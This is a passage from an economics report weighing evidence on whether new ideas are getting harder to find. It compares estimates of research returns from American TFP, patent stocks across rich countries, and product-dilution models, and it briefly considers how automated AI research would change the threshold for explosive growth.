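If the growth rate fluctuates around a constant level, the right-hand side must too, even though log R and log A both keep rising. Their trends must therefore cancel, which requires log A to rise by r for each one-unit rise in log R. Economists can test whether such a stable relation exists. If φ = 1, then β = 0 and log A drops out, so a steady growth rate would require research effort to have no trend, but American research effort clearly trended upward.

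Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, built a model that includes the fully endogenous and semi-endogenous versions as special cases, and derived a new cointegrating relation from it. Using American data for 1953 to 2018, he found evidence against the fully endogenous version and support for others, including the semi-endogenous one. His results consistently fit fishing out, and he forecasts that American productivity growth will continue to slow over the coming decades.

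In the simple equation, a stable relation between log A and log R yields r, and φ = 1 - λ/r. This means φ is negative, the case called fishing out, whenever λ is larger than r. If r is 0.25, φ is negative as long as doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new knowledge by more than 19%. A negative φ is therefore easier to defend than any specific negative value.

Kruse-Andersen's result strengthens the case that productivity and research effort share a trend. It is not fully independent support for a low φ, however, because it comes from the same country and mostly the same decades. Those data lack years in which productivity and research diverged, and a better test for shared trends cannot make up for that.

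### What counts as research effort

Critics of these estimates have mostly questioned the data, including how much research effort really grew. At λ = 1, the estimate of φ rises by 0.6 for each percentage point taken off the annual growth rate of effort. For φ to reach zero, effort would have to have grown by about 0.85% a year instead of 4.3%, and so have slightly less than doubled since the 1930s.

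By Jones's count, the number of scientists and engineers grew by a little over 4% a year between 1950 and the late 1980s. That is close to the 4.3% that Bloom and colleagues estimate from spending, although their estimate covers a longer period. The films and music included in the spending data are therefore unlikely to explain their result. The result would still be wrong if both measures include people whose work adds little to productivity.

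*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2023) gives a reason to suspect this. Erdil and colleagues summarise the point as follows: the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one. If the most gifted people became researchers first, a profession that grew 23-fold had to recruit people of progressively lower ability. Dividing spending by an average wage does not fully correct for that. The wage series has a related weakness, because it tracks college graduates in general, who were a more select group in 1949 than in 2015.

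In the equation, a decline in average ability has the same effect as duplication. If each 1% rise in the number of researchers added only 0.5% to effort after adjusting for ability, φ would be -0.8, the same as in the table at λ = 0.5. For φ to rise to zero, average ability would have to have fallen to about 8% of its 1930s level, which is hard to believe. Declining ability can make fishing out much milder, but removing it would also require substantial duplication or some other error.

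However, the two explanations have different implications for automated research. Human recruits may become less able as more are hired, but copies of an AI system are equally able. If added researchers contributed only half as much as their numbers suggest because they duplicated each other's work, AI systems will do the same, and r stays at 0.28. If the reason is declining ability, r for identical AI systems is 0.56. The threshold for explosive growth would then fall from 78% to 64%, assuming production and research are equally automated. American data on TFP and research spending are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

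Some research may not aim at new knowledge. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards defensive R&D, which protects their market position. If so, effort directed at raising productivity grew more slowly than total effort, and φ is higher than -2.1. Including foreign research would lower φ if it grew faster than American research. If the relevant total grew by 5% a year, for example, φ would be about -2.5.

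A count of researchers leaves out their equipment. The spending measure includes it but converts it at the wage of a graduate, which assumes that equipment prices rise with salaries. If equipment makes up 30% of research costs and its price falls by 3% a year relative to wages, real research effort grew by 5.2% a year and φ is -2.6. This calculation assumes that laboratories can replace people with equipment fairly easily. If they cannot, the scarcer of the two limits progress, and a large rise in the number of researchers may have added little because they lacked equipment. In that case φ is higher than the head count implies, and a slowdown in productivity growth could end once laboratories had enough equipment.

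A long delay between research and its effect on productivity does not affect the estimate of β if research effort grows at a steady rate. The estimate uses the growth rate of effort, not its level, and that rate was the same twenty years ago. Delays matter when the growth rate changes, as it does in short samples.

Estimates for agriculture show most clearly how much the choice of inputs can matter. Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of yields for four American crops between 1969 and 2009 with two measures of research effort. For corn, the implied φ is -6.2 with the first measure and -3.5 with the second. For cotton, it is -1.5 with the first but 1.9 with the second, which would put cotton research above the boundary for explosive growth even at constant effort. The other three crops show severe fishing out on either measure. Since nobody knows exactly which research belongs in the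 economy-wide total, it would be rash to treat the economy-wide figure as accurate to the first decimal place.

Collinearity prevents Erdil and colleagues from choosing the input by how well it explains the path of TFP, which would be the ideal method. Nearly any series that has risen smoothly since 1948 will explain TFP about equally well.

### What counts as new knowledge

TFP grows through new ideas, but it also rises when workers and capital move from badly run firms to better ones. If such reallocation produced a quarter of TFP growth, knowledge grew by only 1.24% a year, and the estimate of φ falls from -2.1 to about -3.1. Correcting for human capital can also lower the estimate, because growth that comes from better-educated workers is not due to new ideas.

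Official statistics may also miss improvements in the quality of goods, in which case knowledge grew faster than measured and φ is higher than estimated. But the error would have to be very large to raise φ to zero. At λ = 1, TFP would need to have risen 41-fold since the 1930s, as much as research productivity fell, while measured TFP rose a little more than threefold.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that TFP growth may have slowed because good ideas have become harder to sell. If researchers find as much as ever but fewer of their discoveries reach the market, TFP understates the flow of new knowledge. But the slowdown contributes less than a factor of 2 to the 41-fold decline in research productivity, and removing it raises φ only to -1.6. For φ and λ both to equal 1, obstacles to selling ideas would have to have kept a 23-fold increase in the growth rate of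 knowledge from showing up in TFP.

One can also accept the data but object to the benchmark. By the working paper's definition, research productivity falls whenever a constant number of researchers fails to produce constant percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues themselves call their definition of ideas convenient, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title.

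In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that TFP grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If TFP rises from 100 to 102 in one year and from 200 to 202 in a later year, its growth rate has halved from 2% to 1%, although researchers added as much as before. On this view, a falling growth rate is expected and isn't evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

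The parameter φ already allows for this, because it is defined in terms of absolute additions to knowledge. Constant increments from constant effort would mean φ = 0, but effort was not constant. TFP is more than three times as high as in the 1930s and its growth rate is a little over half as high, so the absolute gain per year has nearly doubled. The number of researchers has risen 23-fold, so the gain per researcher has fallen by a factor of about 12. Using Philippon's measure therefore reduces the decline from 41-fold to 12-fold, which still indicates fishing out (φ < 0).

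Exactly constant annual increments in productivity would imply an even lower φ. If λ = 1 and research effort grows by 4.3% a year, φ is -2.6. Constant increments imply φ = 0 only if effective research effort has hardly grown, which again requires extreme duplication, a collapse in researchers' ability or a large error in the count of researchers.

The same objection about percentages can be made to crop yields, which can also be criticized as a crude measure of farming technology. However, the OECD reports that better-founded measures of technological progress in American agriculture also show a slowdown, and that a changing climate or more pests do not easily explain it.

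## Patents in the United States and other rich countries

Patents record inventions whether or not they raise productivity. Economists who use patents to measure knowledge often find a much higher φ than those who use TFP. Several estimates for a country's own patents are close to 1. One estimate for the United States is 1.4, which would make knowledge grow explosively even with a constant number of researchers.

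### From patents to a stock of knowledge

In these studies the number of new patents per year stands for the flow of new knowledge, and the patents accumulated from earlier years stand for A. Many economists assume that old patents lose relevance. Abdih and Joutz write off 15% of the stock each year, which is a common choice for American data:

stock this year = new applications + 0.85 × last year's stock

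A ten-year-old application then counts a fifth as much as a new one, and a twenty-year-old application 4% as much. This assumption is strange because ideas don't wear out as machines do. But Abdih and Joutz also tried depreciation rates of 0, 5 and 10% and report that the choice made little difference.

They count applications because the number of patents granted depends on the patent office as well as on inventors. In 1979, for example, grants fell sharply because the office had no budget for printing the patents it had approved.

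Patent counts miss some ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and can rarely patent a better way of organising production. They also give a breakthrough and a trivial gadget the same weight. These problems bias estimates of φ only if the share of ideas that are patented, or the average quality of patents, changes over time. If both stay constant, they affect only δ, the scale of the equation.

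### American patents from 1948 to 1997

Abdih and Joutz measure the flow of new ideas by patent applications from American inventors. They measure the stock of knowledge by all applications to the American patent office, including foreign ones, since American researchers can learn from both. Between 1948 and 1997, domestic applications grew by 1.7% a year, the stock by 1.9%, the number of scientists and engineers in research by 4.3%, and TFP by 1.4%.

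Because all four series drift upwards, Abdih and Joutz use cointegration. They treat the series as a system in which each can respond to the others, and find two stable relations. To interpret them, they assume that TFP has no direct effect on patenting and that this year's applications have no direct effect on TFP. The two long-run relations are then:

log(new applications) = 1.44 log(stock) + 0.21 log(researchers) - 0.023 × year

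log(TFP) = 0.11 log(stock) + 0.009 × year

In the first equation, φ is 1.44 with a standard error of 0.06, which is well above 1 by the usual statistical standards. The duplication parameter λ is 0.21, so doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of patents by only about 15%. When Abdih and Joutz leave foreign applications out of the stock, φ falls to 1. They attribute the difference to the larger pool of knowledge in the total stock. This explanation is incomplete, because a larger pool would make researchers more productive at every date but need not increase the percentage by which their output rises when the pool grows by 1%.

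The finding that doubling the patent stock raises TFP by only about 10% comes from the second equation. Its coefficient on the patent stock is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.14, so the data do not rule out zero effect. Most TFP growth in this equation comes from a time trend of 0.9% a year, which does not depend on patents.

Abdih and Joutz conclude that economists may have misread the American record. Jones took the lack of faster TFP growth as evidence against φ = 1. In the patent data, past ideas help researchers a great deal, but the link between inventions and productivity is weak. One reason may be that inventions take decades to spread through the economy. The economists Diego Comin and Sunil Mulani suggest another reason. Firms that do more patentable research put less effort into general innovations, such as mass production or new accounting practices. Those innovations also raise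 productivity, so a loss in one kind can offset a gain in the other.

Patents might also be a poor measure of knowledge. To check this, Abdih and Joutz dropped them and looked for a stable relation between TFP and the number of researchers alone. They found none, and infer that the patent data don't explain the weak effect on TFP. This result also counts against the semi-endogenous model, in which TFP and research effort should share a trend. Kruse-Andersen did find a stable relation, but he used twenty more years of data and a more general model.

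### A country's own patents and the rest of the world's

American data alone cannot show whether researchers build on their own country's ideas or on everyone's. Michael Porter and Scott Stern (2000) addressed this question in *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, using data on 17 rich countries from 1973 to 1993. They counted the American patents that establishments in each country obtained three years after the research. An American patent cost a foreign inventor around $100,000 at the time, so these patents should represent ideas of some commercial value. Every foreign applicant also faced the same patent office and rules. Most of the estimates exclude the United States, whose inventors had lower costs.

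Each country's stock is the sum of its patents since the early 1970s, in most cases without depreciation. The table gives the percentage change in a country's new patents when its own stock, or the stock of all other countries, is 1% larger.

| Specification | Own stock (φ) | Rest of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Separate constants for each country and each year | 1.19 | left out |
| Time trend and 1967 income instead | 0.84 | left out |
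| Constants for countries, no control for time | 0.02 | left out |
| The same, with the world stock added | 1.03 | -1.05 |
| Time trend, 1967 income and world stock | 0.90 | -1.01 |
| The same, own stock depreciated by 20% a year | 0.86 | -0.47 |
| The same as the fifth row, only years after 1980 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| The same as the fifth row, with last year's patents added | 0.93 | 0.07 |

(In the last row, φ is the sum of the coefficients on the stock and on last year's patents. The last two coefficients on the world stock are statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

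Apart from the 0.02, every estimate of φ lies between 0.84 and 1.19. Porter and Stern take this as support for Romer's assumption of φ = 1 at the level of a single country. Their estimates of λ are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so they also find a good deal of duplication.

They attribute the negative effect of the world stock to what they call "raising the bar". To earn a patent abroad, an idea must be new to the world, not just to the inventor's country. In their model, the distance by which an idea exceeds the country's existing knowledge follows a Pareto distribution, the kind used in Kortum's search model. When other countries learn more, a smaller share of a country's ideas lies beyond the world frontier. The coefficient on the world stock is therefore the help researchers get from foreign knowledge minus the tail index of the distribution. A coefficient of -1 could mean no help and a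 tail index of 1, or substantial help of 0.5 and a tail index of 1.5, so it doesn't show that foreign knowledge makes researchers less able.

For explosive growth, the sum of the two coefficients matters more than either one alone. If every country's stock rises by 1%, then in the fourth row each country's flow of patents changes by only 1.03 − 1.05 = −0.02%. So a country can have φ = 1 with respect to its own stock while φ for the rich countries together is about 0. The negative effect of other countries' stocks also explains the puzzling 0.02 in the third row. Without a control for time, the regression mostly compares years in which all stocks were low with years in which all were high, so the coefficient on a country's own stock also includes the effect of the others' stocks.

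But the sum is far less certain than φ for a country's own stock. It is 0.4 with depreciation, and 1 or more in the last two rows. In any year the world stock is almost the same for every country, so Porter and Stern have only about twenty observations to separate its effect from everything else that changed over time. The undepreciated stock also starts near zero in the early 1970s and rises several-fold in the first decade because the count began then, which makes it look as if a much larger stock produced few additional patents.

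The effect of foreign knowledge may also have changed since Porter and Stern's study. Berkes, Manysheva and Mestieri, in *Global Innovation Spillovers and Productivity*, use a century of patents from many countries and report that citations across borders have risen substantially since the 1990s, mostly to American and Japanese patents in computing, information processing and medicine. Porter and Stern's data end just as this increase begins.

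A country's patent stock can also reflect the laws, universities and industries that made the country inventive. In *Understanding the Drivers of National Innovative Capacity*, Furman, Porter and Stern (2000) control for some of these influences, including income per person, research spending, spending on higher education and the share of research that private firms pay for. With these controls, the estimate of φ is 0.78 (standard error 0.03), clearly below 1.

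Adding the patent stock to this regression greatly changes the other coefficients. The coefficient on the number of scientists and engineers falls from 0.88 to 0.21. One more point on a ten-point scale of patent protection is associated with 22% more patents before the stock is added, but with no increase afterwards. Any lasting trait that makes a country patent heavily raises both its stock and its current flow of patents, and the regression has no separate constant for each country to absorb such differences. The estimate of 0.78 may therefore still overstate how much old ideas help.

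Stern, Porter and Furman also find in *The Determinants of National Innovative Capacity* that patenting depends on a country's own knowledge stock, but that the rich countries converged over the preceding quarter century. If φ were above 1 for a country's own stock and nothing else differed, the countries with the largest stocks would have pulled further ahead. The convergence counts against such a φ but doesn't refute it, because countries like Japan were also expanding their research.

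### Patents in three offices at once

Patents from the American office have a home bias. American inventors hold 53% of them, but only 34% of triadic patents, which are for inventions whose owners sought protection in Europe, Japan and the United States. *Heterogeneous Ideas Production and Endogenous Growth* (Luintel and Khan, 2008) uses triadic patents for 19 rich countries from 1981 to 2000. A triadic patent costs three to five times as much as a patent in one office, so few inventors apply for one for a minor idea.

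Their equation includes last year's patents, which gives each input an immediate effect and a larger long-run effect. It also lets φ differ between countries. The immediate effect of a 1% larger domestic stock ranges from 0.08% in the United States to 0.23% in Ireland. The long-run effect ranges from 0.22% in the United States to 1.10% in Switzerland, and is below 0.5% in all the other countries. The Swiss long-run figure is very imprecise because it is 0.14 divided by 0.127, and the 0.127 has a standard error of 0.071. Luintel and Khan (2009) conclude in the published article that there is little support for endogenous growth.

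The foreign stock has a positive effect in every country, contrary to Porter and Stern's finding. In the United States its long-run effect is 0.25%, so φ for both stocks together is about 0.5. Luintel and Khan weight foreign patents by how much each pair of countries collaborates in research or trades in capital goods, so the knowledge that is easiest to use counts for more.

Luintel and Khan assume that φ changes linearly with the logarithm of a country's average patent stock. A single coefficient therefore generates all 19 countries' values, which makes the variation between them less informative than 19 separate estimates would be. The United States has the lowest φ because it has the largest stock. Luintel and Khan call this pattern fishing out, but φ is positive in all 19 countries, which this report calls standing on shoulders. If φ also falls within a country as its stock grows, then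 a constant φ is the wrong model and past estimates are too high for the future. However, the pattern comes from comparing large countries with small ones, so it shows little about how φ changes within one country over time.

Luintel and Khan also tried the simpler regressions that Porter and Stern used, and the immediate effect of the domestic stock was still below 0.25, so the low values do not come only from the more elaborate method. Differences in the patents counted, the years and the countries must explain much of the gap.

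Two studies that include poorer countries disagree. *R&D, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2004) covers 20 rich countries and 10 others from 1981 to 1997 and finds no evidence for the constant returns that fully endogenous growth requires. Luintel and Khan, in *R&D, Scale Effects and Spillovers*, find increasing returns to the knowledge stock in 31 emerging economies, and a negative effect of foreign research. They add that these economies appear to be in transition and that their growth may slow. In a country where patenting has only recently taken off, an estimate above 1 may reflect the take-off more than the effect of existing knowledge on research.

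### Converting productivity into patents

The patent estimates seem to contradict the φ of -2.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for American TFP. Part of the contradiction comes from the units. If TFP moves as the patent stock to the power e, the change-of-units rule makes the difficulty parameter for patents e times the one for TFP:

1 - φ(patents) = e × (1 - φ(TFP))

At Abdih and Joutz's estimate of e = 0.108, a φ of -2.1 becomes 1 - 0.108 × 3.1 = 0.67. The 0.57 given earlier takes "doubling raises TFP by 10%" literally, but the 10% is rounded, since a doubling at this value of e raises TFP by 7.8%. Porter and Stern's estimates of e for TFP are about 0.05, and Abdih and Joutz cite a range of 0.06 to 0.2 from studies of firms and industries.

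| e | φ = -2.1 for TFP becomes | φ = -4.4 for TFP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | -0.08 |

Different assumptions about duplication explain another part of the gap. The value of -2.1 assumes λ = 1, whereas Abdih and Joutz estimate λ = 0.21. With their estimate, the data of Bloom and colleagues give β = (0.8 + 4.3 × 0.21) / 1.65 = 1.03 for TFP. The 0.8 is the yearly percentage decline in the TFP growth rate and does not depend on λ. The φ for TFP is then -0.03, which converts to 0.9 for patents. This is within the range of Porter and Stern's estimates, so existing inventions could help inventors almost in proportion to their number while a unit of TFP gets no easier to add. However small e is, the conversion cannot raise a φ that is below 1 to 1 or more, so the estimates of 1.19 and 1.44 still contradict the TFP estimates.

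The conversion also assumes that patents and TFP measure the same thing, so that one series is always a fixed power of the other. The data do not support this. At e = 0.108, the patent stock would have had to grow by 13% a year to produce TFP growth of 1.4%, but it grew by 1.9%. Abdih and Joutz's equation fits the data only because its time trend accounts for the rest of TFP growth.

The rule can fail badly, as Luintel and Khan's estimates show. They find that a 1% larger domestic stock raises American TFP by only 0.018% in the long run. Converting their American φ of 0.22 for patents back into TFP at this rate gives a φ of -42, which is not credible. A small e means that patents explain little of TFP growth, not that knowledge, properly measured, has grown ten or fifty times as fast as TFP.

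Setting e to match the two growth rates gives 1.4/1.9, or 0.74. This changes the φ of -2.1 to -1.3, and most of the gap returns. To decide which estimates deserve more trust, we need to examine how a regression on patents can produce a φ of 1 or above.

### Building the stock from the flow

The patent stock is a sum of past values of the series that the regression is supposed to explain. If patents grow by 2% a year for any reason, the stock also grows by 2% a year, and an equation with φ = 1 and no role for researchers fits perfectly. As with TFP, smooth growth does not reveal φ, so the estimate has to come from the years or countries in which patenting departs from its usual path. A surge in patenting raises the flow at once but the stock only gradually.

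American patenting surged in the mid-1980s. Domestic applications grew by about 5% a year after 1985, three times the average for the whole period. Legal scholars and economists disagree about why. Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner blame changes in the patent system. In 1982 Congress set up a single court for patent appeals, which in their view made patents easier to get and to enforce. In the early 1990s Congress required the patent office to fund itself from fees, which gave the office a reason to process applications quickly and cheaply.

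Abdih and Joutz think most of the surge was real. They point to new firms in computing and biotechnology, and to work by Lerner himself with Samuel Kortum that attributes the surge to better management of research. They also cite the economist Roberto Samaniego, who compared patent applications with the falling price of capital goods relative to other goods, a measure of technical progress that does not depend on patent law. The two series moved closely together, and both accelerated in the 1980s. This is good evidence that inventors had more to patent, but it doesn't rule out a change in the number of patents per invention.

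The cause of the surge hardly matters for estimating φ if it lies outside the stock of past patents. Suppose applications have long been constant and then grow by 5% a year for twelve years because a court has made patents more valuable. With 15% depreciation, the annual flow rises by 82% and the stock by only 41%. An economist comparing the two dates would estimate that the flow responded to the stock with an elasticity of 1.75, although past patents had no influence on new ones. New firms or better management would produce the same estimate if they caused the same surge.

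Abdih and Joutz let their equations shift after 1985, which removes some of this bias. But their long-run relation has the same time trend before and after 1985, so it cannot represent a patent system that became steadily more attractive only from the 1980s on.

A similar problem affects Porter and Stern's comparison of countries. If two countries start with the same number of patents a year, patenting might stay constant in one and grow by 6% a year in the other, for reasons unrelated to past patents. After twenty years, the second country would obtain 3.3 times as many patents a year as the first, but its stock, counted from zero at the start, would be only 1.9 times as large, which implies a φ of 1.8. Including the number of researchers removes this bias only to the extent that researchers explain why patenting grew faster. Depreciation makes the stock follow the flow more closely, which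 pulls the spurious estimate towards 1, but not below it.

Porter and Stern checked for several related errors. When they allow for shocks that persist from year to year, φ stays at 1.13 in their main specification, but its standard error triples to 0.21. They note that existing cointegration methods for groups of countries did not quite fit their case, because the stock is the sum of past values of the variable they are explaining. Luintel and Khan find lower values with triadic patents, which is another reason to doubt that φ = 1 is a general feature of rich countries.

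### The downward trend in American patenting

Abdih and Joutz's φ of 1.44 depends on the least discussed term in their equation, a downward trend of 2.3% a year. The stock grew by 1.9% a year and the number of researchers by 4.3%, so without the trend the equation predicts that applications would grow by 1.44 × 1.9 + 0.21 × 4.3 = 3.6% a year. They actually grew by 1.7%, and the trend roughly offsets the difference of 2 percentage points.

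So even at face value, the equation does not imply explosive growth. The patent stock's growth accelerates only if new applications grow faster than the stock. At the observed growth rates, φ being above 1 contributes 0.8% a year and additional researchers contribute 0.9%, which together are less than the drag of 2.3%. Growth would accelerate only if the stock were already growing by more than about 3.2% a year.

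If the trend is merely a change in how often inventors apply for patents, however, knowledge itself faces no such drag. Abdih and Joutz suggest this explanation, following the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought that the rising cost of dealing with the patent system had discouraged applications. The trouble is that such a change affects the stock as well as the flow. Suppose the number of patents per idea falls by q% a year. The flow of patents then understates the growth of new ideas by q points a year, and the stock understates the growth of accumulated ideas by the same amount. In an equation for patents, the resulting trend is

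-(1 - φ) × q

With φ = 1, the two errors cancel and there is no trend. With φ = 1.44, a falling number of patents per idea produces an upward trend. A trend of -2.3% would require the number of patents per idea to rise by 5.3% a year. Since applications grew by only 1.7% a year, the number of new ideas would then have fallen by 3.6% a year for half a century, while the number of researchers multiplied. A steady change in the habit of patenting therefore does not make φ = 1.44 plausible.

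The trend might instead reflect something missing from the equation. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an equation for American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 that includes research equipment. It finds that equipment and researchers complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. If equipment grew more slowly than the number of scientists, a head count would overstate research effort, and a downward trend could offset this error. The trend could also reflect ideas getting harder to find, which φ is supposed to measure.

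Average growth rates show how much depends on this choice. Without a trend, the growth of applications must equal φ times the growth of the stock plus λ times the growth in the number of researchers:

1.7 = 1.9φ + 4.3λ

The table compares the φ from this equation with the φ implied by Bloom and colleagues' TFP data (-2.1 at λ = 1 and -0.03 at λ = 0.21) after conversion at e = 0.74.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.21 |
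|---|---|---|
| American patents, no trend | -1.4 | 0.4 |
| American TFP, converted into patents | -1.3 | 0.2 |

The two measures of knowledge now agree fairly well, as might be expected, since in both cases researcher numbers grew by 4.3% a year and measured results grew much more slowly. Patents therefore do not provide strong independent evidence for a φ above 1. The American patent data give one only with a downward trend that nobody has explained, and without that trend φ is below 1 for any λ above zero.

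## Productivity across rich countries when research is spread over more products

The estimates so far treat all research as adding to a single stock of knowledge. But laboratories work on particular products, and research that improves batteries does little for detergents. If an economy with ten times as many researchers also makes ten times as many products, each product has no more researchers than before. Growth can then stay steady while total research effort rises, even if φ equals 1. Economists call this product dilution, and it is the main alternative to Jones's explanation that φ is below 1.

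### Dividing effort by the number of products

Let Q be the number of products and ω (omega) the strength of dilution. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ (R / Q^ω)^λ A^φ

where A is now the average level of knowledge across products. At ω = 0 the number of products makes no difference. At ω = 1, twice as many products means half as much effective research effort. The models in this dispute differ only in φ and ω:

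| Model | φ | ω | What sets the long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's original model | 1 | 0 | The number of researchers |
| Fully endogenous with dilution | 1 | 1 | Researchers per product |
| Semi-endogenous | below 1 | 0 | Growth in the number of researchers |
| Mixed | below 1 | between 0 and 1 | Growth in the number of researchers, minus ω times growth in the number of products |

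Economists usually call the second model Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter. In *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, Ha and Howitt (2006) explain that products might multiply along with researchers because a larger population contains more people who can enter an industry with a new product. If Q is proportional to population, R/Q depends only on the share of people who do research. A subsidy that permanently raises this share permanently raises growth, as in Romer's model, but a larger population no longer does.

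Jones objects that this requires two parameters to equal exactly 1, which he calls a double knife-edge. If φ = 1 but ω = 0.9, growth rises without limit as the population grows, but very slowly. At λ = 0.5, doubling both the population and the number of researchers would raise growth from 2% to only 2.07%. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the model holds forever, but a weak reason to reject it over a century.

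### Two explanations of the same trends

Suppose researchers and products both increase by 2% a year and TFP grows by 1%. In the semi-endogenous model, these rates imply that r, the returns to research, is 0.5. In the dilution model, growth is constant because the number of researchers per product is constant. Both models fit these trends perfectly, no matter how many years the data cover.

The models' predictions differ when these growth rates change. If research effort starts to grow more slowly but effort per product stays the same, the dilution model predicts no change in TFP growth, while the semi-endogenous model predicts a slowdown. If effort per product keeps rising, TFP growth should accelerate in the dilution model but can stay constant in the semi-endogenous one.

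The slowdown can take a long time to appear. In the semi-endogenous model, the gap between growth and its new long-run rate shrinks each year by a fraction of about (1 - φ) times the growth rate of A. With TFP growth of 1.5%, half the gap closes in 15 years at φ = -2.1 but in about 90 years at φ = 0.5. Fifty years of data can therefore provide much stronger evidence against a strongly negative φ than against a φ of 0.5.

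Most tests add products to the logarithmic growth equation from the earlier cointegration test:

log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ log R - λω log Q - (1 - φ) log A

In the dilution model log A drops out, so steady TFP growth requires log R and log Q to rise together one for one. In the semi-endogenous model log Q drops out, and log R must be cointegrated with log A, as before. Economists therefore test which of these two stable relations appears in the data. They also use unit-root tests to check whether a series such as R/Q drifts or keeps returning to a fixed level.

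### The evidence for dilution

Ha and Howitt applied these tests to the United States for 1950 to 2000. They counted scientists and engineers doing research in five large economies, because American firms also use ideas from abroad. This workforce grew by 4.7% a year on average, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds after 1953. American productivity growth averaged 1.4% and had no significant trend. American spending on R&D stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, which fits the dilution model if the number of products grows in line with GDP.

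Ha and Howitt found no stable relation between productivity and any of three measures of research effort, but all seven measures of effort per product passed the test for returning to a fixed level. They acknowledge that failing to find a relation does not prove that none exists, and that the whole half-century might have been a period of transition. But they argue that lags this long would make the semi-endogenous model untestable and of little use for policy.

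They then fitted both models to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000. Over twelve forecasts, the average error was 8.5% for the semi-endogenous model and 4.4% for the dilution model. The semi-endogenous model kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising.

This is the strongest result in the paper, but it depends partly on the data ending in 2000, in the middle of a productivity boom. American growth has since slowed, and Kruse-Andersen, whose data run into the 2010s, found evidence against the fully endogenous model.

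When Ha and Howitt fitted the models to all the years from 1953 to 2000, the gap between the models' errors nearly disappeared. The semi-endogenous model's best fit had φ = -4.9 and λ = 1, with a typical error of 4.35%, compared with 4.49% for the dilution model and 4.67% for a straight line. Removing one of the semi-endogenous model's parameters, which makes the comparison fairer, gave a φ of -2.8 and an error of 4.63%. The productivity series is therefore about equally compatible with a φ of -4.9, -2.8 or 1.

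The results also depend on how research is measured. Spending was a nearly constant share of GDP, but researchers were a growing share of American workers, which the dilution model cannot explain if the number of products grows with employment. Leaving out space and defence research, which surged in the 1950s and early 1960s, makes the trends fit the semi-endogenous model better. Civilian research spending rose steadily relative to GDP, while growth in the number of civilian researchers did not slow significantly. Ha and Howitt prefer to include military research because much of the modern computer and aircraft industries grew out of it, but their forecasts favour the dilution model either way.

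Dividing spending by GDP also changes what φ = 1 means. GDP rises with productivity, so in this version of the model research spending must grow with A just to keep growth constant. Ha and Howitt justify this by the increasing complexity of technology. If R is spending in constant prices, the division adds a factor A^(-λ) to the equation, and φ becomes 1 - λ instead of 1. At λ = 0.5, φ would be 0.5. The two sides therefore agree more than their labels suggest, since both models can imply that each further advance costs more.

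Jakob Madsen extended the comparison to other rich countries in 2008. According to Herzer, Madsen used data on 21 OECD countries from 1965 to 2004 and on 14 of them from 1900, measuring research by patents or spending, and products by trademarks, GDP or employment. Madsen found strong evidence that research and products rise together, although not always one for one, and only weak evidence of a stable relation between research and TFP. In most of his regressions, TFP grew faster where research per product was higher, but faster growth of research itself had no significant effect.

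Saunoris and Payne, in *An Empirical Note on R&D Growth Models with Regional Implications* (2011), note that Madsen's evidence for dilution is weaker across countries than over time. Their own test uses US research spending from 1960 to 2007. A 1% rise in the number of products is associated with a 1.10% to 1.29% rise in spending, depending on how products are measured, and none of these estimates differs significantly from 1%. Once they account for the number of products, they find no significant relation between spending and TFP.

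Elsewhere the results vary with the sample. Ang and Madsen (2009), in *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain the Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production*, report strong support for dilution in six Asian economies between 1953 and 2006. Industry-level studies are less favourable to dilution. Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya (2014), in *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory*, found support for the semi-endogenous model in ten manufacturing sectors in six rich countries from 1979 to 2001. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* reports support for dilution in a panel of countries, but for the semi-endogenous model in a panel of OECD manufacturing sectors.

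### Herzer's objections

Herzer reviewed 17 studies that test the two theories against each other. By his count, nine support the dilution model, three the mixed model and one the semi-endogenous model. Three fit none of these models, and one is evidence against the semi-endogenous model but doesn't support dilution. He puts the study by Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues among the three that fit none of the models, because several of its coefficients have the wrong sign. He argues that each of the 17 studies has at least one serious flaw.

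Many of these studies measure knowledge by patents. Herzer calculates that the American patent stock grew by 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2014. If patents were a good measure of knowledge, output per worker should have grown by about 4.3% a year, but it grew by 1.6%.

Gaps in the research data are another problem. The Asian study had no figures for Korea before 1968 or for Singapore and Taiwan before 1971, and only one year of figures for China before 1978. Economists usually fill such gaps by interpolation. If the interpolated values are far from the true ones, they can hide a real relation between research and TFP, which biases the tests against the semi-endogenous model. Ha and Howitt also had no data before 1965 for the four countries other than the United States, so they relied on Jones's estimates. Most of the decline in the growth of research effort occurred in the early part of their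 sample.

Herzer also warns of spurious regressions. A series that drifts upwards, such as the research share in many of these studies, cannot have a lasting proportional effect on a growth rate that does not drift, yet the estimated effect may still be statistically significant. Even a real positive effect would be compatible with both theories, because a rise in the research share temporarily speeds up growth in the semi-endogenous model too.

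His most telling example concerns unit-root tests, which require the economist to choose how many past changes in a series, or lags, to include. The share of researchers in American employment roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. Yet the test classifies this share as returning to a fixed level when it includes one lag, the number that standard criteria select, and as drifting when it includes four. Ha and Howitt's finding that all their measures of effort per product are stable may be an error of this kind, at least for the measures based on researchers.

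### Herzer's own estimates

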